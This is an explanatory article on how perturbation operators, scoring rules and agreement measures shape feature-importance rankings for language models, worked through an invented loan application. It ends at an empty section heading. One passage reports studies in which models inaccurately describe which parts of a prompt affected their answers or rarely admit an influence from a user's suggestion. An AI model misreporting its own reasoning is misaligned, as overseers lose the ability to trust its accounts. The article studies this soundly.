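# Do feature-importance rankings for language models depend on how the input is perturbed?

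## What is a feature-importance ranking for a prompted language model?

A feature-importance ranking orders the parts of a model's input by how strongly each one affects the output. For a prompted language model, the parts are pieces of the prompt. The usual way to rank them is to remove or change one piece at a time, rerun the model, and record how much the reply changes. This is meant to show how much the model relies on each piece.

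Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models share this core, although many came from work on images or tables and looked unrelated. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarize the measurements. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by combining them in different ways. The perturbation operator, or operator for short, is the rule that determines what replaces a removed feature. An analyst can delete a feature, blank it, replace it with a typical value or turn it into its opposite, and the resulting rankings may disagree.

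An invented example makes the pieces concrete. A bank sends a language model this application and asks for one word, "approve" or "decline":

- Income: £42,000
- Existing debt: £9,500
- Employment length: 6 years
- Age: 34
- Postcode: M14
- Loan purpose: car repair

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten language models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, written as text with fields such as age, sex, loan duration and purpose. When the fields were given as simple name-and-value pairs, with no worked examples in the prompt, none of the models beat a plain logistic regression. A lender would want to know what such a model's decisions depend on.

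### What counts as a feature

A feature is any unit of the prompt that the analyst chooses to score. The smallest practical unit is the token, the piece of text that a language model processes at one step, which may be a word or part of one. A token ranking of the loan prompt has separate entries for the label, the currency sign and each fragment of the figure, so it has no single entry for income. Removing one fragment of "42,000" may also change the applicant's stated income to £42.

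Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, met the same difficulty when they extended Captum, an open-source library for explaining models. Changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" produces a city that does not exist in Florida, and the model may respond oddly for that reason alone. Captum therefore lets users define words, phrases or whole sentences as features. Users can also group related features, such as city and state, so that they change together and share one score.

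Larger units suit longer prompts. Miglani and colleagues treated each of four worked examples in a film-review prompt as a feature and found that all four lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, "Positive". Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, scored a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or a tool's output as a single unit. A document-level ranking cannot show which sentence in a document affected the output. The field is the natural unit for the loan prompt, so the ranking has six entries, one per field.

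### What to measure at the output

The most direct measure is the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.90 with the full application and 0.60 without employment length, that field scores 0.30. For longer replies, Miglani and colleagues fix a target response and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related score based on how much including a prompt token raises the probability of the response.

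Using log probabilities instead of probabilities does not change the order of fields whose removal lowers the probability. The order can change when removing some fields lowers the probability and removing others raises it. For example, if the probability starts at 0.50, a fall to 0.20 is a smaller change than a rise to 0.90 on the probability scale (0.30 against 0.40) but a larger one on the log scale (0.92 against 0.59).

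A coarser measure is whether the most likely decision changes. In the employment example, "approve" remains the likelier answer, so the field scores zero. Analysts often make this measure less coarse by sampling several replies and calculating the share that differ, as Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*.

When the reply is free text, such as a letter explaining the decision, there may be no single answer to compare. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embedding for a reduced prompt was to the one for the full prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, objected to comparing single replies, because two replies to an identical prompt already differ by chance.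 They instead sampled a set of replies to each version of the prompt and tested whether the similarities between the sets fell outside the variation within the original set. Such distances can show that removing the postcode changed the letter, but not whether the change favoured the applicant.

Probability and log-probability can be used only with models that report them. Zeng and colleagues used only open-source models for the one task in their benchmark that needs these values. Flips and text distances need only the model's replies, so they work with any model an analyst can query, but they require repeated runs.

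### From outputs to scores

Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$, and $x_{-i}$ for the same prompt after the operator has changed feature $i$. The general score is

$$s_i = \text{difference}\big(M(x),\, M(x_{-i})\big),$$

and the ranking sorts the features by the size of $s_i$. This version changes one feature at a time. Other scoring rules change several together, and the scoring rule is a separate decision from the operator. To keep the two apart, let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $u(S)$ be the measured output when the features in $S$ keep their original text and the operator has changed all the others.

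Leave-one-out scoring perturbs a feature alone:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Keep-only scoring starts from a prompt in which every feature is perturbed and restores just one:

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing).$$

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a feature's effect over every set of other features that might be present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

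If we start with every feature perturbed and restore the features one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when feature $i$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders. The weights in the formula come from this averaging.

In a hypothetical example, only income and debt are perturbed, and the other four loan fields keep their original values. The probability of "approve" is 0.20 with both perturbed, 0.50 with only income restored, 0.40 with only debt restored, and 0.90 with both restored. Restoring income first adds 0.30, and then restoring debt adds 0.40. Restoring debt first adds 0.20, and then restoring income adds 0.50. Averaging over the two orders gives income a Shapley value of (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40 and debt a Shapley value of (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30.

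| Scoring rule | Income | Existing debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Keep-only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shapley | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Restoring both fields raises the probability by 0.70, and only the Shapley values add up to that. Naudot and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the output is 1 only when two features are both present. Leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores total 2 even though the combined effect is 1. Shapley values are guaranteed to sum correctly only if the same set of features always yields the same output. Naudot and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when the analyst samples a new reply each time a set recurs, and that storing and reusing the first reply restores it, though the stored reply is still a single random draw.

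With two features, all three rules produce the same order, because the gap between the scores is always $u(\{1\}) - u(\{2\})$. With three features, the orders can differ even when the operator stays the same. Suppose either income or employment length is enough to show steady earnings, so that including one or both adds 0.60 to the probability, while loan purpose adds a separate 0.20. Leave-one-out gives income and employment length zero, because removing one has no effect while the other is present, and ranks loan purpose first. Keep-only gives 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, and Shapley gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, so both rank loan purpose last.

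The rules also differ in how many prompts they require. Leave-one-out on the loan prompt requires the original and six altered prompts. Exact Shapley values require all 64 combinations of fields, and that number doubles with each additional feature, so for token-level rankings analysts approximate the values by sampling feature orders at random.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Decisions that flip or hold lead to a pair of scores with more familiar names. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, define the necessity of a feature as the share of trials in which changing it changes the output, and its sufficiency as the share in which keeping it, with the other changeable features removed or masked, preserves the output. With $y$ for the original decision, $x_{+f}$ for the prompt that keeps only feature $f$, and $n$ valid trials,

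$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big], \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If changing the income field turns "approve" into "decline" in two trials out of three, income has a necessity of 2/3. Pawar and colleagues ran three trials per feature, so with no invalid replies a score can take only four values, and a ranking of six fields would have to contain ties.

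Necessity is leave-one-out scoring with decision flips as the output measure. Sufficiency is close to keep-only scoring, but it does not subtract the model's output when every field is perturbed. So if a model declines every blank application, it will also tend to decline one that shows only a postcode, which makes the postcode look sufficient for a rejected applicant.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can order the same features differently. Pawar and colleagues tested eight models on choosing a financial adviser for a client and on rating the risk of a prompt. They compared the necessity and sufficiency orders of the three features that each model named as most influential. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 for the adviser task and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the risk task. The low agreement on the adviser task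 may be partly due to a change in how the input was perturbed, because they substituted a contrasting value to measure necessity but replaced the other fields with "[UNKNOWN]" to measure sufficiency. In the risk task they deleted text for both measurements, and agreement was higher, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

Other papers use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a factor's necessity is its frequency among inputs that receive a given outcome, with no comparison of an input before and after a change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) bases sufficiency on how many outcome-changing edits disappear once the feature is held fixed. For text classifiers, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) estimates a token's necessity by perturbing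 many subsets that contain it, which makes the score closer to a Shapley-style average than to leave-one-out. A necessity of 0.7 therefore means little without its definition. Below, both terms are used as Pawar and colleagues define them.

### One prompt or many

Each score described so far is for a single prompt. An averaged ranking combines scores from many prompts to describe how a model tends to behave on a task. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports averaged rankings for three language models and a conventional tree-based model on loan data, using the SHAP family of Shapley approximations. Loan grade, annual income and interest rate ranked near the top for all four models, but the language models gave relatively more weight than the tree-based model to fields such as loan purpose and home ownership.

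The measured quantity may also change. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) computes Shapley values for the effect of prompt-wording choices on accuracy over a large set of questions, and finds that the most important choice was different for every model shown. This result concerns how often models are right rather than why a model gave a particular reply.

A ranking averaged over applicants and a ranking for one applicant are not interchangeable. If age matters only for applicants over 70, it may sit near the bottom of the averaged ranking and at the top for a 75-year-old. Averaging signed scores can also hide an important field, because one that helps half the applicants and harms the other half by the same amount averages to zero.

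### Scores that do not come from perturbation

An attribution method is any procedure that gives each feature a score, and some do this without editing the prompt. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up these responses along a path from a reference input to the real one. Miglani and colleagues note that gradient methods need the model's weights, whereas perturbation needs only the ability to run the model. Attention methods score tokens using the model's attention weights, which govern how much information each token passes to later ones. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares attention and perturbation as separate methods.

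Anyone can inspect the two prompts and two replies behind a perturbation score, but that doesn't make the score neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, including what it means for a feature to be absent and what the input is compared with. For a perturbation score, the operator determines both.

### Why people want a ranking

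One reason to rank features is debugging. When Azime and colleagues applied Captum's attributions to their loan models, they found that the application's ID number, which has no bearing on creditworthiness, strongly influenced decisions. Bias audits look for the same kind of influence from more sensitive details. Rauba and colleagues show an example in which a model's answer to a request for legal advice depends on the person's name, which should not matter. Miglani and colleagues found that the name "Dave" and the pronoun "His" made a model more likely to list golf among a lawyer's interests and less likely to list cooking. In the loan prompt, an auditor would look first at age and postcode.

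More recently, researchers have used these rankings to check whether a model can correctly say which parts of its input affect its answer. Zeng and colleagues removed each of three components of an arithmetic prompt in turn and asked the model which removal would change its answer most. The model chose an instruction to report a smaller number than it had calculated, but it had been ignoring that instruction. The component that affected the answer was the request to give it in hours. Pawar and colleagues found that in 57.6% of adviser recommendations, a feature the model had left out of its stated top three scored higher on necessity than at least one it had included.

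Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models whether a user's suggestion had determined their answer, then checked each claim by sampling four new answers without the suggestion. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for suggestions that determined the answer and for those that did not, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Most models rarely reported an influence that the test had detected.

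All of these checks use perturbation scores as the standard for judging the model. Zhou et al. and Zeng et al. computed the scores by removing text, while Pawar et al., in the adviser task, replaced each field's value with the most different valid one. A model that does poorly against scores from one kind of perturbation might do better against scores from another.

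## In what ways can an input feature be removed or changed?

To find out how a feature such as an income field affects a language model's output, an analyst has to send the model a different prompt. Most machine-learning models accept only a complete set of inputs, so, as Covert and colleagues point out, removing a feature requires a convention for filling the gap. A language model accepts text of any length, so the analyst can actually delete the feature, but the shortened text is a new prompt with its own meaning.

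Write $f(x)$ for the measured output and $o(x,i)$ for the prompt after operator $o$ has changed feature $i$. Many operators pick the replacement at random, so $o(x,i)$ is in general a random input, and the score compares the original output with the average output over those random picks:

$$s_i(o) = d\big(f(x),\ \mathbb{E}[f(o(x,i))]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, for instance the absolute difference. Suppose the probability of "approve" is 0.90 for the real application. The operator substitutes the incomes of three other applicants, £18,000, £31,000 and £75,000, and the probability becomes 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The average is 0.75, so income scores 0.15. Some studies average the distances instead, which here gives (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.18. The two results differ because the rise at £75,000 cancels part of the falls in the first calculation and counts as further change in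 the second.

### Deleting the feature or marking it as missing

Each operator below changes the income and leaves the other five fields unchanged, so the model can still estimate the original income from six years in a job and a debt of £9,500.

Deleting only the value leaves a line that reads "Income:". The label still shows that the form asks for an income, and the model may interpret the gap as a refusal, a clerical error or no income at all. Deleting the whole line removes the label too, so the application looks like one from a lender that never asks about income. Both deletions require only the ability to send a prompt, and both shorten it, which moves the later fields to earlier positions.

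How natural the edited text looks depends on the size of the unit removed. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) tests how well models withstand edits to different parts of a prompt. In one example, deleting one word from the description of the model's role leaves "You are Assistant, a sentiment classification," while deleting the whole description leaves a clean instruction to identify the sentiment of a text. Pawar and colleagues similarly chose deletion for their risk-rating task because each risky passage could be removed without damaging the ordinary request around it.

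A feature's value can be replaced with a marker, as in "Income: [UNKNOWN]". This removes the amount but keeps the label, and adds an explicit statement that the information is missing. That statement can itself affect the decision, so Pawar and colleagues did not use markers as their main test of necessity in the adviser task. For example, a model that has learned ordinary lending practice might decline any application with a required field missing. Income, debt and employment length would then all score highly, but their scores would reflect the model's rule about incomplete forms more than the weight it gives each field.

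Encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, have a dedicated mask token that they learn during training to treat as a blank to fill in. Most chat models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time, and have had no such training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a framework for testing explanations under more than one operator, used mask-based operators only with encoders because masking produced degenerate outputs in autoregressive models. The training matters more than the choice of symbol. For example, INVASE, a method described by Covert and colleagues, replaces missing features with zeros during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as "missing" and not as a quantity.

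### Hiding the feature inside the model

An analyst who runs the model locally can remove a value without changing the prompt's layout. One way is to replace each token of "£42,000" with a padding token, the filler that software adds to short texts so that it can process several at once. Another is to set each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to zeros. Both methods leave "Income:" followed by a few empty slots, so the prompt's length and the position of every other field stay the same.

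Replacing a feature with padding or zeros is not necessarily neutral. Software normally makes a model ignore padding, so the model may not have learned a consistent response for when it has to process padding as content. The meaning of a zero depends on the kind of data. Covert and colleagues list three image methods that set removed pixels to zero. In a spreadsheet, a zero in the income column would mean that the applicant has no income. A token embedding made of zeros usually corresponds to no word.

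Blocking attention removes a feature without changing the text. The line still reads "Income: £42,000", but the analyst changes the model's attention so that no later token can take information from the tokens of the amount. The block has to cover every layer and every later position. If it covers only the final position, where the model produces its decision, the amount can still affect the decision through the tokens in between, such as those of the debt field. This method tests what the model would do if it could not read the amount. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot be used on models that companies offer only through a paid interface.

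### Putting something else in the same place

Replacing a token with a random one gives a line such as "Income: £lantern". This removes the amount and keeps the length roughly the same, but the model now has to process an unrelated word, so the test is close to measuring how it responds to nonsense. PIZZA, an open-source attribution library from the research company Leap, can instead replace a token with its $n$th nearest token, so that a larger $n$ gives a less closely related replacement. It also works with closed models, but for these it uses the tokenizer and embeddings of GPT-2, an older open model, so the tokens it perturbs may differ from the ones the tested model reads.

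Replacing a feature with a neutral or average value keeps the application plausible. If the bank's applicants earn £31,000 on average, the line becomes "Income: £31,000", and the score measures the effect of swapping the applicant's income for a typical one. In the example above, the probability at £31,000 was 0.80, so income would score 0.10. For an applicant who already earns £31,000, income would score zero, no matter how much the model relies on income in general. Postcode and loan purpose have no average, so the analyst has to pick something else, such as the most common value.

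Permutation replaces a feature's value with one from another record, giving "Income: £18,000" on one draw and "Income: £75,000" on the next. Every value is real, but it may not fit the rest of the form. For example, an employment length of 25 years, copied from an older applicant, makes no sense for a 34-year-old. Permutation requires a collection of other applications and several draws, and it measures how the model's output changes when the applicant is given someone else's income.

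Retrieval infill also borrows from other examples, but without looking for a value of the same kind. Basu and Chakraborty replace tokens with tokens sampled from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out those that point to a particular answer. In the loan prompt, this could give "Income: kitchen months". The method preserves length but destroys the content. In their film-review example, the analyst keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive" and perturbs the rest of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", and retrieval infill leaves "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that the filter is imperfect, and the borrowed tokens may still hint at the answer.

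A language model can also write the replacement. Given the other five fields and a blank, it might propose "Income: £38,000", which fits the applicant's age and job history. The result reads naturally, but it brings the writing model's own assumptions into the test, and a good guess may be so close to the original that the tested model's output hardly changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two such methods for text. Polyjuice generates varied and realistic alternatives to a sentence. MiCE searches for edits that flip the tested model's prediction and uses them as the explanation.

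### Marginal and conditional filling-in

Permutation and model-written replacements represent two general ways of filling in an absent feature. Let $x[i \leftarrow v]$ be the application with value $v$ in field $i$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the values of all the other fields. Marginal filling-in draws the value from the whole population and ignores the rest of the form. Conditional filling-in draws it from people whose other fields match:

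$$\text{marginal: } \sum_v p(v)\, f(x[i \leftarrow v]), \qquad \text{conditional: } \sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x[i \leftarrow v]).$$

Suppose applicants earn either £18,000 or £42,000, and our applicant earns £42,000. The probability of "approve" is 0.50 with the lower income and 0.90 with the higher. Half of all applicants earn each amount, so marginal filling-in gives an average of 0.70, and income scores 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Among applicants who share our applicant's debt, job history and other details, 80% earn £42,000. Conditional filling-in therefore gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and income scores 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. The conditional score is lower because it measures only what stating the income adds to the other fields, which already make the higher income likely.

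Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, which the fields of a loan application are not. Conditional filling-in is also harder. Few banks would have many applicants who match on five fields, so in practice the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution with another model.

When a scoring rule perturbs several fields together, as keep-only and Shapley scoring do, marginal filling-in can draw the missing values jointly or separately, a distinction made by Covert and colleagues. A joint draw takes the substitute age and employment length from the same person, while separate draws may give a 20-year-old 25 years of employment. A third variant draws uniformly from the whole range, regardless of how common each value is, so an income of £2 million is as likely as one of £30,000.

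For tokens, the tested model can supply the conditional distribution itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* asks how likely the response would be if one prompt token could have been anything. A language model reports only the probability of the next token given the earlier ones, whereas filling a gap requires the text on both sides. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step:

$$p(t \mid \text{before}, \text{after}) \;\propto\; p(t \mid \text{before})\; p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, t).$$

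The method replaces a token in the prompt with candidate tokens, which keeps the prompt's length the same. It then takes a weighted average of the original response's probability over all candidates. A candidate gets a high weight if it follows naturally from the text before it and makes the text after it likely. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the real token to this average. A negative score means the response is more likely, on average, with the candidates than with the real token.

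An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it covers the model's entire vocabulary at each position. It also requires access to the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's. The paper tests the method on eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. The distribution also reflects the model's predictions about text, which may differ from the facts of any population. In a passage about a police officer searching a room, one small Llama model gave "customs" and "security" much higher probabilities than "police". If a model filled in the income field this way, the values would be based on its predictions about loan forms, not on what the bank's customers earn.

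### Opposites, near neighbours and paraphrases

Contrast substitution replaces a value with its opposite, as in "Income: £9,000". The form stays complete and the new value is valid, so the test measures the effect of reversing the value. Pawar and colleagues define the opposite by the type of field. Values on an ordered scale move to the far end, yes-or-no values flip, and categories or free text change to the listed alternative that shares the fewest tokens with the original.

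These rules leave some awkward cases. An income of £42,000 may be in the middle of the bank's scale, so the analyst has to choose between a very low income, which could turn an approval into a refusal, and a very high one, which probably would not. Token overlap is also a crude guide to meaning, since "vehicle maintenance" shares no word with "car repair" but describes much the same purpose. The score therefore depends on both the available alternatives and the rule for choosing among them.

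A similar-value substitution replaces a value with the closest alternative in the list of values. Pawar and colleagues move ordered values to the next interval, change numerical ratings by one point, and replace text fields with the alternative that shares the most tokens. The income line might become "Income: £43,000". A paraphrase keeps the amount and changes only the wording, as in "Income: forty-two thousand pounds". *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* does this by replacing 10% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, or by swapping one sentence for an equivalent. Both methods preserve nearly all the information, so a large score indicates sensitivity to the exact figure or wording, and a small score does not mean that the model ignores income.

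Covert and colleagues consider a feature removed, rather than merely changed, when its original value no longer affects the output. Two applications that differ only in income should therefore become indistinguishable once income is removed. Deleting the income line meets this criterion, as does replacing the income with a fixed average. Contrast and similar-value substitution do not, because the replacement depends on the original value. Contrast substitution, for example, turns a low income into a high one and vice versa. Blurring part of an image also fails because large shapes remain visible. These operators can still be useful, but their scores measure the effect of a particular change, not the effect of withholding all information about the feature from the model.

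### When the new prompt is unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data, and the model may respond to it erratically. If removing the income produces such an input, the decision may change because the prompt is unusual rather than because the income is missing. Miglani and colleagues warn of this problem when deleting single tokens or inserting padding, and recommend replacements that fit the context, such as one city for another.

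Changing a feature can make an input unusual in several ways. The text itself can be odd, as in "Income: £lantern". Ordinary values can be odd in combination, such as an age of 34 with 25 years of employment. A zero embedding or a blocked attention link puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Other changes have little effect of this kind, and an application with an income of £43,000 is hardly stranger than the original. Basu and Chakraborty argue that every intervention creates inputs from outside the training data, with different side effects for different operators. This is too strong if it means that all operators make inputs equally unusual.

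For most language models, researchers can't directly check whether a changed prompt is out of distribution, because developers seldom publish the full training data. They often judge by how natural the prompt seems to a human reader. This can be misleading, since text from the internet includes blank forms, unfinished sentences and typing errors. "Income:" with nothing after it may be more common in the training data than a reader would expect.

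### What tools and studies use

Software often sets the operator by default. The standard SHAP software uses marginal filling-in, according to Covert and colleagues. LIME, another widely used tool, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many perturbed inputs, and its operator depends on the type of data. For images, it inserts a default such as grey pixels. For a category in a table, it draws a category other than the one in the record, so it fails the test for full removal described above. For text, it deletes words at random. If two analysts report "LIME scores" for the loan application, but one treats it as a table and the other as text, their scores measure the effects of different changes to the input.

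Captum leaves more of the choice to the user, who can specify a reference value for each field or a distribution to sample from. In the example by Miglani and colleagues, "Dave" becomes "Sarah", "Palm Coast" becomes "Seattle" and "lawyer" becomes "doctor". The score for "lawyer" therefore measures the effect of being a lawyer instead of a doctor, and a different reference job could give a different score. For the film-review prompt, they compared the prompt's worked examples with a prompt containing none, which amounts to deleting them. PIZZA also lets the user choose between replacing a token and deleting it.

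Research on whether explanations are faithful has usually used deletion. Basu and Chakraborty note that ERASER, an influential benchmark for such explanations, uses only deletion. They tested both deletion and retrieval infill, and found that the same explanation could pass with one and fail with the other.

### The ZIP score: several operators in one number

Some methods change the input in more than one way. *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) introduced the ZIP score to find which words matter in zero-shot prompts, here short general instructions without worked examples, such as "Let's think step-by-step". The score pools three kinds of word change: replacement with a synonym, replacement with a co-hyponym (another member of the same category, such as "dog" for "cat") and deletion.

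GPT-4 proposes the synonyms and co-hyponyms. A first filter discards any altered prompt whose measured similarity in meaning to the original is 30% or less, and GPT-4 then checks the remaining ones for grammar and sense. An average of about nine altered prompts per word survive. The tested model answers each problem with the original instruction and with every altered one. For a task with definite answers, the score is

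$$\text{ZIP}(w_i) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_t(P, P_{ij}),$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $k$ is the number of altered prompts for word $w_i$, and $d_t$ is 1 if the answer to problem $t$ changes and 0 if it does not. For translation, $d_t$ is the difference in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

The paper illustrates the calculation with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and the question of whether 29 is prime. Replacing "breath" with "pause" leaves the answer correct, but replacing it with "look" changes the answer to "composite". The filters reject a third replacement, "glimpse", so one of the two remaining replacements changes the answer, and "breath" gets a ZIP score of 50 for this problem. To account for chance variation, Gohari Sadr and colleagues also rerun the original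 prompt once for each altered version, and call a word significantly important only if a statistical test shows a difference between the two sets of results.

A test of the ZIP score used 20 simple prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, ZIP ranked the key word first in 90% of the prompts, compared with 60% for LIME. This supports using ZIP to find words that determine an answer, but it does not isolate the benefit of mixing operators, because LIME also calculates its scores differently. The top word varied across real tasks. For "Let's think step-by-step", it was "step-by-step" on a set of algebra problems, with a score of 28.44, and "think" on a common-sense reasoning task, with a score of 3.80.

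Pooling replacements and deletions into one score hides which kind of change produced the effect. Suppose a word has nine altered prompts, eight replacements and one deletion. If only the deletion changes the answer, ZIP is about 11, whereas it is about 89 if all eight replacements change the answer and the deletion does not. The score therefore mostly measures sensitivity to replacement, even though the definition gives deletion equal prominence. The mixture can also vary from word to word, because the grammar check applies to deletions too. If removing a word breaks the sentence, its score may come entirely from replacements, yet it is ranked with words whose scores include a deletion.

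The ZIP score also hides the direction of an effect, because a change from wrong to right adds as much to it as a change from right to wrong. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that replacing "irrelevant" with "unrelated" in one instruction led GPT-4o mini to overlook numbers written as words and make errors, while removing "step-by-step" from the "deep breath" prompt improved its accuracy. They cite these cases as a reason to use both replacement and deletion, and the cases do show that each can reveal something. Reporting a separate score for each kind of change would keep the information lost in the average and require no extra model runs.

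### The operators side by side

All twelve operators below act on the line "Income: £42,000". "Prompt" in the access column means the analyst only needs to send text and read the reply.

| Operator | Resulting line | What stays or enters | Access needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the value | "Income:" | Label stays; the line looks unfinished | Prompt | What if the applicant left this blank? |
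| Delete the line | No line | No trace of the field; shorter prompt | Prompt | What if the form did not ask? |
| Missing-value marker | "Income: [UNKNOWN]" | Label stays; a statement of missingness enters | Prompt | What if the income were declared unknown? |
| Padding or zero embedding | "Income:" and empty slots | Label, length and positions stay | Token or embedding inputs | What if these positions held no word? |
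| Blocked attention | "Income: £42,000" | All text stays | Model internals | What if the model could not read this? |
| Random token | "Income: £lantern" | Label and rough length stay; an unrelated word enters | Prompt, word list | What if this were nonsense? |
| Average value | "Income: £31,000" | A typical value enters | Prompt, population average | What if it were typical? |
| Another record (permutation) | "Income: £18,000" | A real value enters; it may clash with other fields | Prompt, other applications | What if it were someone else's? |
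| Retrieval infill | "Income: kitchen months" | Length stays; stray text enters | Prompt, other applications | What if irrelevant text stood here? |
| Model-written value | "Income: £38,000" | A value that fits the other fields enters | Prompt, a model to write it | What if it were what the other fields suggest? |
| Contrast substitution | "Income: £9,000" | An opposite value enters | Prompt, list of valid values | What if it were the reverse? |
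| Similar value or paraphrase | "Income: £43,000" or "Income: forty-two thousand pounds" | Nearly all the information stays | Prompt, list of values or synonyms | Does the exact figure or wording matter? |

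## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Two operators applied to the same loan application give two rankings of its six fields, which an analyst can compare using a measure of similarity. Several measures are in common use, and they can give different results for the same pair of rankings. Some weight every position equally, while others use only the top positions or give them extra weight.

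A small example shows the difference. Let A to F stand for income, existing debt, employment length, age, postcode and loan purpose, and suppose three operators give these orders:

- Ranking 1: A B C D E F
- Ranking 2: B A C D F E
- Ranking 3: A B D C F E

Compared with ranking 1, ranking 2 swaps the top two fields and the bottom two. Ranking 3 keeps the top two in place and swaps the middle two and the bottom two.

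### Measures of the whole order

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and asks whether both rankings put the same one higher. With $n_c$ pairs in the same order, $n_d$ pairs in opposite orders and $d$ features,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Six features make 15 pairs. Ranking 2 reverses two of them, A–B and E–F, so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Ranking 3 also reverses two, C–D and E–F, so its tau is the same.

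Spearman's rho uses the distance each feature moves. If $r_i$ and $q_i$ are the positions of feature $i$ in the two rankings,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - q_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

In both comparisons four features move by one place, so the sum is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Tau and rho both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Tau is usually smaller, as *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) notes, so the same pair of rankings can pass a cutoff of 0.8 with rho and fail it with tau. The exceptions occur when a feature moves many places, because rho squares each move. If income drops from first place to last and everything else moves up one, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.14. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses tau for single explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and rho for overall trends.

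Spearman's footrule adds up the moves without squaring them:

$$F = \sum_i |r_i - q_i|.$$

The footrule, which adds up how many places each feature moved, is 4 for both rankings. Its maximum for six features is 18, so the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 − 4/18 = 0.78. *RankingSHAP* (2024) chose the footrule over Kendall's tau because it is easy to interpret.

Kendall's W summarizes any number of rankings at once. Add up each feature's positions across $m$ rankings to get a total $R_i$, and let $\bar{R}$ be the mean of those totals. Then

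$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}.$$

For the three rankings, the totals from A to F are 4, 5, 10, 11, 17 and 16, with a mean of 10.5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 145.5, so W is (12 × 145.5)/(9 × 210) = 0.92. W runs from 0 to 1 and equals $(1 + (m-1)\bar{\rho})/m$, where $m$ is the number of rankings and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rho between pairs of them. Unrelated rankings therefore have an average W of $1/m$, so a value of 0.5 for two operators means no relation. W can also be high when one ranking disagrees with all the others. If eleven operators give the same order of six fields and a twelfth gives the exact reverse, W is still 0.69.

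Tau, rho and the footrule each give rankings 2 and 3 the same score, but ranking 2 has a different top feature, so an applicant who asks what mattered most would get a different answer.

### Measures of the top

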